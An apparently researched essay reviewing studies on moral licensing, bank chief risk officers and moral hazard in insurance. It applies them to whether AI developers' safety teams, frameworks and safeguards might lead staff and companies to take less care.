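An employer can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random which workers hear about its good works. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They posed as an ordinary employer, so the workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each worker had to transcribe ten scanned images of German text, about 30 words each, usually for $1.20. Workers were paid a tenth when they accepted the job and the rest when they finished. They could skip any image without losing pay by reporting it as illegible, although nine out of ten images were easy to read.

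List and Momeni counted workers as cheating if they called a readable image illegible or took the advance without finishing the job. Some workers read that the company would donate the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programs. Others read the same message, with the donation made "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". List and Momeni expected the added words to license more cheating because they invite workers to take credit for the donation.

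Without any message, 20.9% of workers cheated. With the plain message 24.7% did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157), and with the added words 27.1% did (p = 0.021). Lying about legibility changed most clearly, rising from 5.6% to 10.1% under the second message. But the difference between the two messages was not statistically significant, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea about credit. List and Momeni also conceded that workers may have assumed a charitable employer would be lenient or would not check their work, which would increase cheating without changing how workers felt about themselves.

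The working paper reports over 3,000 workers and a 20% rise in cheating, while the journal version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports over 1,500 workers and a 24% rise from the same experiment. Across all six groups, 3,022 workers accepted the job. The baseline group and the two donation groups described above total 1,514 workers, and the cheating rate was 20.9% in the baseline group and 25.9% in the two donation groups combined, a 24% rise. In a fourth group, workers saw the donation message before they decided whether to take the job, and 22.6% of them cheated. Adding this group to the other two donation groups gives a rise of about 19%, which is probably the working paper's "20%". It also raises the p-value to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The smaller sample gives a stronger result because it leaves out this group, which cheated at close to the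 baseline rate.

In the remaining two groups, List and Momeni replaced part of workers' pay with a donation to UNICEF, keeping the total at $1.26 per worker. When the full amount went to wages, 19.8% of workers cheated. That share was 24.7% when workers earned $1.20 and 30.0% when they earned 90 cents. This may be a warning to companies that pay for visible good works out of ordinary budgets, although the workers who earned 90 cents may have cheated because of the low pay, since no group earned that amount without a donation.

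### Why another team found the opposite

List and Momeni's theory allows for either result. In their model, a worker chooses an amount of cheating X to maximize

U = W − G(X, C) + B(X) − A(W, C) · X

where W is the wage, C is the employer's giving, G is guilt, and B is what the worker gains by cheating. A is how kind the employer seems, so the last term is the cost of wronging a kind employer. Giving may reduce guilt, which is licensing, but it also increases goodwill. Suppose that faking one more image costs a worker 10 cents' worth of guilt and 5 cents' worth of goodwill. If a donation changes these to 6 and 7, the total falls from 15 to 13 and he cheats more. If guilt falls only to 9, the total rises to 16 and he cheats less.

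In the experiments in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), a company's charitable giving seems to have created goodwill that made workers cheat less. Burbano and Chiles hired 697 people online to make five market research calls for an eyewear company. They secretly owned all five numbers and let every call go to voicemail. Each worker's script included a different extension number, so they could tell who had left messages. About 45% of the workers reported all five calls without attempting any. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, while the others read that customers got a second pair free. Workers who read about the giving misreported about 0.65 fewer calls out of five, compared with an average of 2.5. A signed honesty pledge reduced misreporting about as much, and combining the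 two added little. Neither reduced false claims for bonuses.

*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 3,907 workers had to paste information into the contact forms of five interior designers' websites. The researchers again owned the websites. Among workers who read that the company gave 5% of its profits to community and environmental causes, 18.8% skipped at least one form, compared with 22.0% of those who read nothing extra. This 3.2-point reduction is not significant by itself, and neither is the 3.8-point increase in cheating after List and Momeni's plain message. After Burbano and Chiles adjusted for differences between workers, the reduction was three to five points and significant. One of their adjustments was for how long the job took, which is questionable because skipping forms makes the job shorter.

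Another group in the 2022 experiment read that the employer would review 5% of jobs for quality. The giving message had almost no additional effect when combined with this warning. Workers who received the warning were less likely to agree that the employer trusted them (72% against 78%). Burbano and Chiles suggest that monitoring reduced the trust that shared values depend on, but they call the evidence exploratory. Another possible explanation is that the two measures overlap, since each discourages cheating.

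Burbano and Chiles think their results conflict with List and Momeni's because of who gets the credit. They argue that workers feel licensed to misbehave when an employer tells them that they themselves are doing good, but not when it tells them that the company is. Their own data offer some support, since workers who said they volunteered or donated more often were about three points more likely to skip forms and four points more likely to claim false bonuses. A follow-up survey four months later gave similar results, which makes it less likely that cheats had exaggerated their good deeds to feel better, but people who lie about their work may also lie about volunteering.

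The jobs differed in other ways that could matter. List and Momeni approved every worker's record before the job began, so cheating could not damage anyone's rating on the site. That left almost nothing to keep workers honest except conscience, which licensing is supposed to weaken. Their donation was also a share of the wage bill, which may have reminded people earning $1.20 of money that could have gone to them. And the donation did not depend on how well anyone worked, whereas callers who skipped calls in the eyewear job let down a company whose sales provided glasses for children. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

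Suspicion of the employer can also make workers behave worse. Before the phone experiment, Burbano and Chiles described a similar job to about 200 full-time American employees and asked how likely they would be to lie. Those who read about the free glasses and believed the company was doing good said they would lie less, while those who read about them and didn't believe it said they would lie more, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The question about belief came after the one about lying, so some people may have doubted the company to justify their answer. Still, a company's good works might backfire among staff who see them as publicity and so are unlikely to feel virtuous because of them. In contrast, *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who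 cared most about helping others.

### Safety spending is not charity

A donation to UNICEF doesn't make scanned pages easier to read, so any extra cheating that follows it only hurts the employer. If transcribers become careless after hearing about a donation, the explanation must involve their feelings or expectations. A safety team, by contrast, reduces some of the harms that looser scrutiny would increase, so reviewers also have a sensible reason to check less, which makes licensing harder to detect.

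Licensing may also be weaker when the good deed and the later behavior concern the same harm. Effron and Monin found that onlookers are less ready to excuse a blatant lapse when it is of the same kind as the earlier good deeds. Engineers who see product review as part of the company's safety effort also have a reason to do it well, as the eyewear callers may have had. Those who see safety as another department's work are closer to List and Momeni's transcribers, who got credit for a donation they did nothing to bring about. If credit licenses people, congratulating all staff on the new safety framework would be riskier than asking them to help apply it.

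None of the workers in these experiments made decisions on a company's behalf. They worked alone for ten or twenty minutes for an employer they would probably never deal with again, and List and Momeni warn that permanent employees may respond differently. Burbano and Chiles deliberately studied cheating that hurts the employer, whereas a rushed product review may hurt users and help the company release a feature before a rival does. Their favorable result depends on workers feeling that they share the employer's values, and in a company that prizes speed, that feeling could make an engineer more willing to hurry. In List and Momeni's model, goodwill restrains cheating only because cheating harms the employer. If a rushed review helps the employer, goodwill would encourage it, as would the weaker guilt.

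## Does putting someone in charge of risk make everyone else take more?

A chief risk officer oversees the risks that a whole company takes. The job became popular at American banks in the early 2000s, after accounting scandals led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. These officers are probably the closest parallel to an AI safety team that researchers have studied, because banks and AI developers both make money by taking risks and both hire specialists partly to show that they take those risks seriously. Banks with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest financial contracts before the 2008 crash. But when a later law forced some banks to appoint one, economists found no clear effect on how risky those banks were.

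### More of the riskiest derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a loan. The traditional kinds are futures and forwards, which fix a price now for a purchase later. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a set price. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. The seller of a credit derivative typically collects regular fees and owes a large sum if a particular borrower fails to repay. Banks trade many derivatives over the counter, directly with each other instead of on an exchange. Each bank then depends on the other to pay, and may be unable to get out of the contract at the price it expected.

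In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 to find out why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply just after regulators had tried to reduce risk-taking. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, but no more likely to use futures and forwards.

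A 2017 press release on Newswise gives JP Morgan as an example. The bank promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. Its credit derivatives had almost tripled a year later, and by 2008 they were more than twenty times as large. The release puts the 2008 holdings at just over $8 billion, but JP Morgan held trillions of dollars' worth by then, so somebody probably misread a table in thousands, which wouldn't change the ratios. The whole market for credit derivatives was booming in those years, so this growth shows little by itself.

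Comparing 157 banks is better evidence, but it has the same weakness as Ormiston and Wong's study of chief executives, because nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. A bank that plans to expand into credit derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer who understands them. Its holdings would rise after the appointment even if the new officer did nothing to encourage the increase.

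### What the risk officers wanted

Pernell and colleagues suggest that the appointments raised risk partly because the officers favored the new derivatives. Risk specialists had gained influence at banks during the crises of the 1980s and lost it during the boom of the 1990s, when executives worried less about disaster. Pernell says the specialists responded by rebranding themselves, emphasizing how much they could add to profits and arguing that the financial cushions banks kept as a margin for error did nothing for shareholders. Derivatives appealed to them as a way to raise risk to the limit regulators allowed.

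Risk officers called their aim maximizing risk-adjusted returns, or earning as much as possible for each unit of risk. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) describes how banks learned to express different risks as one figure, economic capital, which estimates the largest loss likely in a year. Suppose one trade is expected to earn $10 million with a largest likely loss of $100 million, and another is expected to earn $30 million with a largest likely loss of $200 million. The returns are 10% and 15% of the amount at risk. An officer told to maximize risk-adjusted returns would choose the second trade, even though its largest likely loss is twice that of the trade an officer told to limit losses would choose.

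This aim also makes mistakes about risk matter more. If the largest likely loss on the second trade is really $400 million, its return is only 7.5%, and the first trade was better. An officer who ranks trades this way will tend to pick the ones whose risk the bank has underestimated. Such errors are more likely with a new credit derivative than with futures, which traders have used for centuries. That would explain why banks with risk officers held more of the new contracts but no more of the old ones.

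Compliance specialists more often have the opposite bias. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), an announcement of a talk by Dobbin, summarises earlier research in which compliance staff exaggerated the threat of government punishment because a bigger threat made their jobs more important. Dobbin argued that risk officers instead made themselves important by promising both to satisfy the law and to raise profits. Dobbin's working paper *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016) also describes a role for other powerful groups, and its full title names chief executives and fund managers. If those groups wanted higher profits, risk officers who promised them were partly responding to commercial pressure.

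Risk staff do not always develop this agenda. Mikes studied two banks closely, under the invented names Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and interviewed 53 risk staff at five others. Risk staff at Fraser Bank kept extending their measurements to new areas, even after crises had cast doubt on their methods. Those at Goethebank distrusted numbers for risks that were hard to measure, and gave senior managers scenarios and expert opinions instead. Working more closely with the business gave them more say in its decisions but made them less clearly independent. Canada also gives reason for doubt, because many of its banks appointed chief risk officers before the crash but had nothing like the same trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether the Canadian officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors kept them under better control.

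### What the other managers assumed

Pernell and colleagues also suggest that appointing a risk officer led managers on the trading desks to police their own risky behavior less, an effect they call organizational licensing. But the explanation Pernell gave her university is about reassurance. She suggested that appointing an executive to take charge of risk signalled to other managers that someone else was already handling it, so they had less reason to be careful.

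A trading-desk manager could take more risk after a risk officer is appointed without feeling virtuous. Moral licensing would require the manager to take some credit for an appointment someone else made, as List and Momeni's transcribers may have done for their employer's donation. To feel reassured, the manager only has to believe that the risk officer would catch a bad trade.

Data on derivatives cannot easily separate moral licensing from moral hazard. Derivatives were at the center of the risk officer's job, so both explanations predict that holdings would rise. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to look at conduct that no risk officer covered, such as how honestly staff sold loans. Only licensing predicts that this conduct would get worse.

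A bank's holdings don't show who proposed a trade or who decided not to question it, so it is also hard to tell whether managers relaxed or risk officers wanted more risk. The result for futures and forwards fits the second explanation better, because managers who had stopped being careful might have bought more of everything. But managers may never have worried about futures, in which case relaxing would have changed only their use of the newer contracts. A stronger test would compare officers with different amounts of power. If officers pushed banks toward derivatives, the powerful ones should have had the most effect, whereas an officer with no power could still have raised risk by reassuring colleagues.

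### Banks that had to appoint one

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law and the rules that followed it required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their boards. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Some banks already had these arrangements, while others set them up only because they had to. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses this difference as a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides subjects into groups roughly as a researcher would.

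They collected data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. For each requirement, they compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that were also large enough but already complied. The banks had until 2015, so the researchers left out the years between the law and each bank's compliance. Leaving out the control variables, they estimated:

risk = β₀ + β₁ · forced + β₂ · after + β₃ · (forced × after)

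The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. In this difference-in-differences method, β₂ captures the change in risk after the law among banks that already complied, and β₃ captures how much that change differed at banks the law forced to act. If the new committees and officers made banks safer, β₃ should be negative.

Risk fell sharply in both groups after the law. β₃ was small and not significant for risk committees, but for risk officers it was highly significant at 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points of daily share price movement. That is an increase of 23% relative to the median bank, which seems to support Pernell and colleagues.

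But the increase depends on what happened during the crisis. The banks that already had a risk officer became riskier than the others in 2008 and 2009, so their risk could fall further afterwards. If their daily movement fell from 3.0% to 1.5%, while movement at the other banks fell from 2.4% to 1.3%, the falls would be 1.5 and 1.1 points, and β₃ would be 0.4 points even if the new officers did nothing. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. They also found no significant effect of the new officers on derivatives trading or on the expected chance that a bank would default.

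Banks with established risk officers fared worse in the crisis. This could be because those officers encouraged risk-taking, or because banks with riskier businesses were the first to appoint them.

The test of risk officers was also very small. Of the 23 banks above the $50 billion line, 19 already had one, so the law could change only four. The researchers counted an executive as a risk officer only if the title contained "risk", which excluded chief credit officers, so some of the four may have just renamed an existing job. A second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above a legal threshold with banks just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. It showed no significant effect of risk committees. Almost no banks were close enough to the $50 billion line to use it for risk officers.

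The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also concludes that neither risk committees nor risk officers had a causal effect. This is reasonable evidence that risk committees had no effect, but the result for risk officers mostly reflects that four banks were too few to settle the question. The study could have missed a moderate effect of risk officers in either direction.

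The study also covers officers whom banks had to appoint, whereas Pernell and colleagues studied banks that chose to appoint one, often to show compliance with less specific laws. AI developers have mostly set up safety teams by choice, so Pernell and colleagues' earlier study matches their situation better, even though its design is weaker. The two studies also cover different periods. Pernell says that risk officers largely turned away from risky derivatives after the crash, so even if appointing them had raised holdings in 2005, it might not have done so in 2012.

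### Power and appearance

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the new arrangements might not have changed risk overall. After looking more closely at their risks, some banks may have cut back while others decided they could take more. Or banks may have appointed an officer without giving them any power.

Other research suggests that giving risk managers power matters more than just having them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, and found that banks with higher scores took less risk. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. The banks in both studies chose their own arrangements, so careful banks may have given their risk officers more power. Better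 share returns also don't necessarily mean that a bank took less risk.

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London investment office lost $6 billion in 2012. They weren't enough to prevent the loss, but we can't tell from this case whether the bank would have lost more without them.

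An office with little power may still change what people believe. Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) tested this with diversity programs in six experiments, reported in *Presumed Fair*. White people and men judged companies that had diversity policies, training or awards to be fairer to minorities and women than companies without them, even when it was clear that the company had treated those groups unfairly in promotion, hiring or pay. They were also slower to recognize discrimination at companies with these programs, and reacted more harshly to employees who complained of it.

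The participants had done nothing good themselves, so licensing is a poor explanation. They took the program as evidence of fairness, which is false assurance. This helps fill a gap in the bank data, which can't show what managers believed. It also suggests that if an engineer at an AI company warns that a feature is unsafe, colleagues may take the warning less seriously because the company has a safety team that hasn't objected. They may even see the engineer as a troublemaker. This is a guess from a different subject, but the people who judged the complaints belonged to groups that had little to lose from the discrimination, and a product manager may likewise have little to lose from a feature that harms users.

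### When an AI safety lead is like a risk officer

The parallel is closest where a safety lead's aims are similar to the bank officers'. Many AI safety researchers, though, chose the field because they worry about catastrophe, and few trained to maximize returns. They also lack an accepted unit of risk, so they cannot easily calculate how much risk would be most profitable. An AI safety lead may therefore be more like the compliance staff who exaggerated threats than the risk officers who welcomed risk.

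But bank risk specialists also began with a reputation for preventing losses, and changed their aims when executives stopped valuing it. A safety lead could do the same if the company gives credit for launches that go smoothly and none for delaying or stopping one. Paying the lead mostly in company shares would add to the pressure. Bank specialists still face such pressure. Meyer (2026), in *Bank chief compliance officers need to adjust their risk tolerance*, urges compliance officers to move from constraint toward "enablement" and become entrepreneurial leaders. That advice may suit a bank whose compliance office blocks everything, but at an AI developer it would encourage a safety lead to treat any safety margin as waste, much as the risk officers treated financial cushions. A safety framework makes this easy because it sets thresholds, and a lead under pressure could help the company take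 each model as close to them as possible.

How long a cautious aim lasts depends partly on whom the lead reports to. A lead who reports to the head of product relies on that person for promotion and budget, but might have to delay that person's launches. Dodd-Frank tried to avoid this by having the risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as the chief executive. The results from the four banks don't show whether this worked, so the best evidence for reporting to the board is still the comparisons between banks, which could have other explanations.

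A risk or safety lead's access to decisions matters as much as whom they report to. AlixPartners' *The Re-Rating Of Financial Services Risk And The Impact For CROs* (2026), a survey of chief risk officers at financial companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, found that companies excluded one in three from strategic decisions on AI, digital assets and new products. Some former AI company staff have said that their safety teams had too little authority. A safety lead who is left out of decisions cannot push the company toward risk, but may still reassure everyone who assumes that the lead approved the product, in which case the company loses some of its ordinary scrutiny and gains very little in return.

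Giving the lead more power would not necessarily remove the reassurance, because colleagues have better reason to rely on a lead who can stop a launch and may check even less themselves. This need not make the company less safe if the lead checks what they have stopped checking. But even a cautious, independent lead who could delay any launch would not have protected the invented developer's email tool if product managers wrongly assumed that the safety team had looked at it.

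## Is a safeguard like an insurance policy?

An insurance policy pays for an accident after it happens, while a safeguard makes the accident less likely. Either can lead a company to take less care. Carelessness caused by insurance makes accidents more common, but a safeguard that works usually leaves everyone with less risk even after the company becomes less careful. The comparison with insurance fits better inside a company, where product managers may not bear the losses from accidents they cause.

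### What economists mean by moral hazard

Insurers were using the term "moral hazard" by the late 19th century for the tendency of insured people to be less careful. Kenneth Arrow brought it into economics in a 1963 article on medical care. He wrote that people would ideally insure only against events outside their control. But carelessness affects the chance of a house fire, and the cost of an illness depends partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how freely that doctor prescribes.

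Mark Pauly replied in 1968 with a short comment, *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, which treated patients' overuse of medical care as an ordinary response to price and not a moral failing. A patient with full insurance uses care as if it were free. She may know that this raises premiums, but if 10,000 people share the cost, an unnecessary $500 scan adds only five cents to her own. All the patients would be better off if everyone skipped unnecessary care, but none gains by doing so alone.

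An insurer could avoid the problem by writing the required care into the contract, if it could check. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that moral hazard arises because one party can't see what the other does. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks. An employer who could watch the repairman would penalize laziness. An employer who can see only when the machine breaks has to pay him more the longer it lasts, and in the example the repairman then makes half the effort he would make if watched. Holmstrom also proved that any further information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

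*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) distinguishes insurers who can observe how careful their customers are from those who can't. Insurers who can't observe this usually leave customers with part of the loss, often through a deductible, the amount a customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Insurers who can observe it may charge careful customers less. AI companies are somewhere in between, because an executive can see that a product review took five days instead of twelve, but not how hard the reviewer thought.

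### Paying for a loss and preventing one

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separated insurance from prevention in 1972. Loubergé (1998), in *Risk and Insurance Economics 25 Years After*, credits them with the first rigorous economic analysis of the subject. They called reducing the chance of a loss "self-protection", as when a homeowner replaces faulty wiring. They called reducing the size of a loss "self-insurance", as a sprinkler does, though it involves no insurer. At an AI developer, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is self-protection, and being able to shut down a misbehaving agent within seconds is self-insurance.

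Ehrlich and Becker found that people who buy more insurance have less reason to limit the size of their losses. The effect on self-protection, meaning efforts to prevent losses, can go either way. The blog Healthcare Economist explains that insurance narrows the gap between a good year and a bad one, so there is less to gain from preventing the bad one. But if the insurer can see precautions and lowers the premium for them, buying insurance may encourage them. An insurer that inspected AI developers might have this effect.

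Their analysis covers one person who chooses both insurance and precautions. A product team at an AI company usually chooses only its own precautions, after another team has built the safeguard.

### How much care is worth buying

Suppose a developer is about to launch a feature that could cause an accident costing $1 million. Counting in thousands of dollars, the loss is 1,000. The developer spends e on care, such as testing and review, and the chance of an accident is 0.1/(1 + e). With no care the chance is 10%, and each extra thousand reduces it by less than the one before. If the developer bears a share s of any loss, it expects to pay:

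e + s × 1,000 × 0.1/(1 + e)

The developer should spend more on care until another $1,000 would reduce its expected losses by less than $1,000, which happens when 1 + e = 10√s. A developer that bears the whole loss (s = 1) therefore spends 9 on care, and the chance of an accident is 1%. If someone else will pay three quarters of the loss (s = 0.25), the developer spends only 4 and the chance doubles to 2%.

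Now suppose that the developer bears the whole loss but has a safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, whatever the level of care. Care now removes less risk, so the developer again spends 4 on it. The chance of an accident is 0.5%, compared with 0.25% if the developer had kept spending 9, so the drop in care has undone a third of the safeguard's benefit.

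| Who bears the loss | Safeguard | Care | Chance of accident | Developer's expected cost | Everyone's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all | No | 9 | 1% | 19 | 19 |
| Developer bears a quarter | No | 4 | 2% | 9 | 24 |
| Developer bears all | Yes | 4 | 0.5% | 9 | 9 |
| Developer bears a quarter | Yes | 1.5 | 1% | 4 | 11.5 |

These costs exclude the price of the safeguard and any insurance premium. An insurer that covered three quarters of the loss would need to charge at least 15 to break even, so the developer would pay 24 in total. Like Pauly's patients, it would end up paying for its own carelessness. It might still buy the policy if it couldn't survive a $1 million loss.

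The developer spends the same on care and expects the same costs in the second and third rows, so its own accounts would look identical. In the second row, it saves 5 on care but adds 10 to the expected loss, most of which other people pay. In the third row, it also saves 5 compared with keeping care at 9, but it adds only 2.5 to the expected loss and pays all of it, so cutting care is sensible. An outsider who knew only that the developer had halved its testing budget would need to know who pays for accidents or how often they occur to tell the two cases apart.

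The size of the offset depends on the formula linking care to risk. Suppose instead that every extra $1,000 of care removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. The benefit of the next $1,000 then depends only on how much risk is left, so the developer stops at the same level of risk with or without the safeguard. The offset is complete, and the safeguard saves the company money without making anyone safer. It is hard to know which formula better fits software testing. Early tests probably find the obvious faults and later ones find less, which favors the first formula, but that is a guess.

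In both formulas, a safeguard never raises the risk if the developer judges its effect accurately, but it can if the developer is mistaken. Suppose the developer believes that its safeguard removes three quarters of the risk when it removes only a tenth. The developer still reduces its care from 9 to 4, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% without the safeguard to 1.8% with it. Given this belief, the formula implies that the developer would be safer without the safeguard whenever it removes less than half the risk.

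### What insured people and banks do

Most research on moral hazard in health insurance concerns what people spend once they are ill, which Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, call ex post moral hazard. Ex ante moral hazard is taking fewer precautions beforehand, and it is the kind that matters for a company deciding how much to test. Finkelstein (2014), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, concentrated on the two best-known American experiments and, according to Econlib, found strong evidence of ex post moral hazard in them.

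In the first experiment, which began in 1974, researchers at the RAND Corporation assigned nearly 6,000 people to insurance plans that either made care free or charged 25%, 50% or 95% of their bills up to a yearly limit. Manning and colleagues (1987) reported that spending on people with free care was about 45% higher than on those who paid 95%. Spending fell by roughly 2% for every 10% rise in price. In the second experiment, Oregon held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. People who gained coverage through the lottery were about 30% more likely to be admitted to a hospital over roughly the following year.

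Nyman (2007) says that charging patients more in the RAND experiment cut their use of care, including appropriate hospital procedures, with little or no measurable effect on their average health. He disputes the usual conclusion that all the extra care used by patients who paid less was waste.

RAND also provides some evidence about precautions. Brook and colleagues (1983) found that free care had no significant effect on smoking or weight. This fits the theory, because the insurance covered medical bills but patients still had to live with the illness. People who bear most of a loss have good reason to avoid it, even if someone else pays for the part that is easiest to measure.

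A driver is a closer comparison for an AI developer, because careless driving can hurt other people. When American states made car insurance compulsory, some drivers who had been uninsured bought it. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased traffic deaths by about 2%, and that laws limiting drivers' liability for accidents increased deaths by around 6%. But Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003) found no evidence of moral hazard in French car insurance, where premiums rise after each accident. Parra and Winter also doubt that liability insurance reduces care much in practice. Drivers can be injured in their own crashes too, which limits how much insurance can reduce their care.

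Banks are a closer comparison still, because they are companies that profit from taking risks. Deposit insurance, a government promise to repay customers if their bank fails, prevents panics in which customers all withdraw their money at once and ruin a sound bank. But it also gives customers less reason to avoid a reckless bank. Between 1908 and 1917, eight American states introduced deposit insurance for state-chartered banks, while federally chartered banks generally remained outside these schemes. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019) found that insured banks took more risk and drew deposits away from uninsured banks nearby.

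Comparisons between countries have mixed results. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) studied 4,109 banks in 96 countries and found that generous insurance was associated with riskier banks in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but with safer banks and more stable banking systems during it. Countries choose their own insurance schemes, and some introduce them because their banks are in trouble, so both studies are weaker evidence of cause than the early American experiments.

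In the American case, the insurance covered depositors, and banks became riskier because depositors stopped watching them. A published safety framework could have a similar effect if it reassured a developer's customers or investors enough that they stopped asking questions. The developer would then face less pressure to be careful, even though no one had covered its losses. But unlike deposit insurance, a framework doesn't compensate customers, so those who pay attention still have a reason to worry.

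### Does a good reputation work like insurance?

An accident can cost a company more in lost customers than in legal damages. Paul Godfrey (2005) argued that charitable giving protects a company against part of this cost. People who think well of a company are more likely to treat a failure as bad luck or an honest mistake, so they punish it less.

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested this with an event study of 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against American companies between 1993 and 2003. An event study measures how far a company's share price moves beyond what would be expected from the rest of the market. Share prices fell less at companies with a record of good works for communities or society. Good works aimed at customers, employees and other business partners gave no protection. Minor and Morgan (2011) found a similar benefit when large American companies recalled products,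 although a record of avoiding harm protected them more than a record of doing good.

If a good reputation softens the penalty for an accident, it also weakens the reason to avoid one. Suppose that 300 of the developer's 1,000 loss in the example above is legal damages and 700 is lost business. If a safety framework halved the lost business, the developer would bear only 650. It would then cut care from 9 to about 7, and the chance of an accident would rise from 1% to about 1.2%. This is moral hazard rather than licensing, since the company takes less care only because it expects to be forgiven. Moral hazard could also explain why Ormiston and Wong found more later misconduct at companies with more good acts on record, if the good acts caused any of it.

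But other researchers have found little or no protection. Kang, Germann and Grewal (2016) followed more than 4,500 companies for up to 19 years. Companies tended to do more good works after behaving badly, but the good works did not make up for the financial harm. Event studies cover only the first few days after bad news, so a company may get an early benefit that fades as the facts come out.

Janney and Gove (2011) studied companies caught backdating stock options, or choosing an earlier date for an executive's options to make them worth more. Companies with a good general reputation for responsibility were partly protected, but those known specifically for good corporate governance suffered a worse reaction, apparently because they looked hypocritical. This matches how Effron and Monin's onlookers judged individuals.

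If a safety framework likewise increased the blame for an accident it was supposed to prevent, raising the developer's total loss from 1,000 to 1,200, the developer would spend about 10 on care and the chance of an accident would fall to 0.9%. Unlike a charitable donation, a framework also leaves a written record of what the company promised, such as a published threshold, which investigators can compare with its conduct. Many American courts allow juries to consider a company's own safety rules when deciding whether it was negligent.

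Event studies can't yet test this for AI because few companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and several of those had no publicly traded shares. The protection Godfrey describes also depends on the public not knowing who was at fault, so it should be weakest where investigators can reconstruct what happened. A developer that keeps good records of its reviews would therefore gain less protection from its reputation, which would give it more reason to do the reviews properly.

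### Who pays when AI goes wrong?

The share of the loss that an AI developer bears varies with the kind of harm. Users bear some losses themselves. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. Courts don't always enforce such limits, and the limits don't bind a stranger whom a user harms with the product. Developers also pay for some harm. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies of books. The claims concerned deliberate copying, not an accident, but the writers could identify their books and had a law that covered them. But someone who loses money to a scam that used a chatbot may never learn which chatbot it was.

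Strictly speaking, economists call harm to strangers an externality, because moral hazard normally involves a contract between the person taking care and the person bearing the loss. Parra and Winter note that this distinction is loose, since laws and social norms are also a kind of contract. Either way, a company that doesn't bear a loss has too little reason to prevent it.

Bankruptcy law limits what even a fully liable company can lose. If the developer in the example were worth only 250, it could pay at most 250 of its 1,000 loss, so it would choose the same low level of care as a developer insured for three quarters of the loss. Parra and Winter describe a New York taxi business whose owner put its cabs into separate companies with few assets, so that someone hit by one cab could claim very little. Large AI developers can afford to pay for ordinary accidents, but a serious enough cyberattack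 or epidemic could cost more than any of them is worth.

The incentive to take care is also weaker when several companies are involved in one accident. Suppose one company makes an AI model, another uses it to build an email assistant, and a third runs the assistant for its staff. If a court divides the damages equally, each company bears a third, and in the economic model each spends less on care than it would if it bore the whole loss. A negligence rule can restore the incentive by making a company liable if its care falls below a set standard. But Parra and Winter point out that such a rule doesn't discourage a careful company from doing too much of a risky activity, and there is no agreed standard for software.

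An AI developer might also expect the government to rescue it. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may come to depend on a few developers so heavily that no government could let one of them collapse. Managers who expect a rescue may worry less about a ruinous accident. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, count implicit insurance as a source of moral hazard, and an expected rescue is a form of implicit insurance.

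Research on banks only partly supports this. German governments guaranteed the debts of public savings banks until the European Commission required them to stop in the early 2000s. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) found that the banks then cut off their riskiest borrowers, so the guarantees had probably encouraged risky lending. But Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), who compared banks across wealthy countries, found no evidence that guarantees made protected banks riskier, except for publicly owned ones. Instead, the protected banks' competitors took more risk. Protection lets a bank borrow cheaply and win customers, which lowers its rivals' profits and gives them less to lose. Among AI developers, an expected rescue of the market leader could therefore make the other companies less careful.

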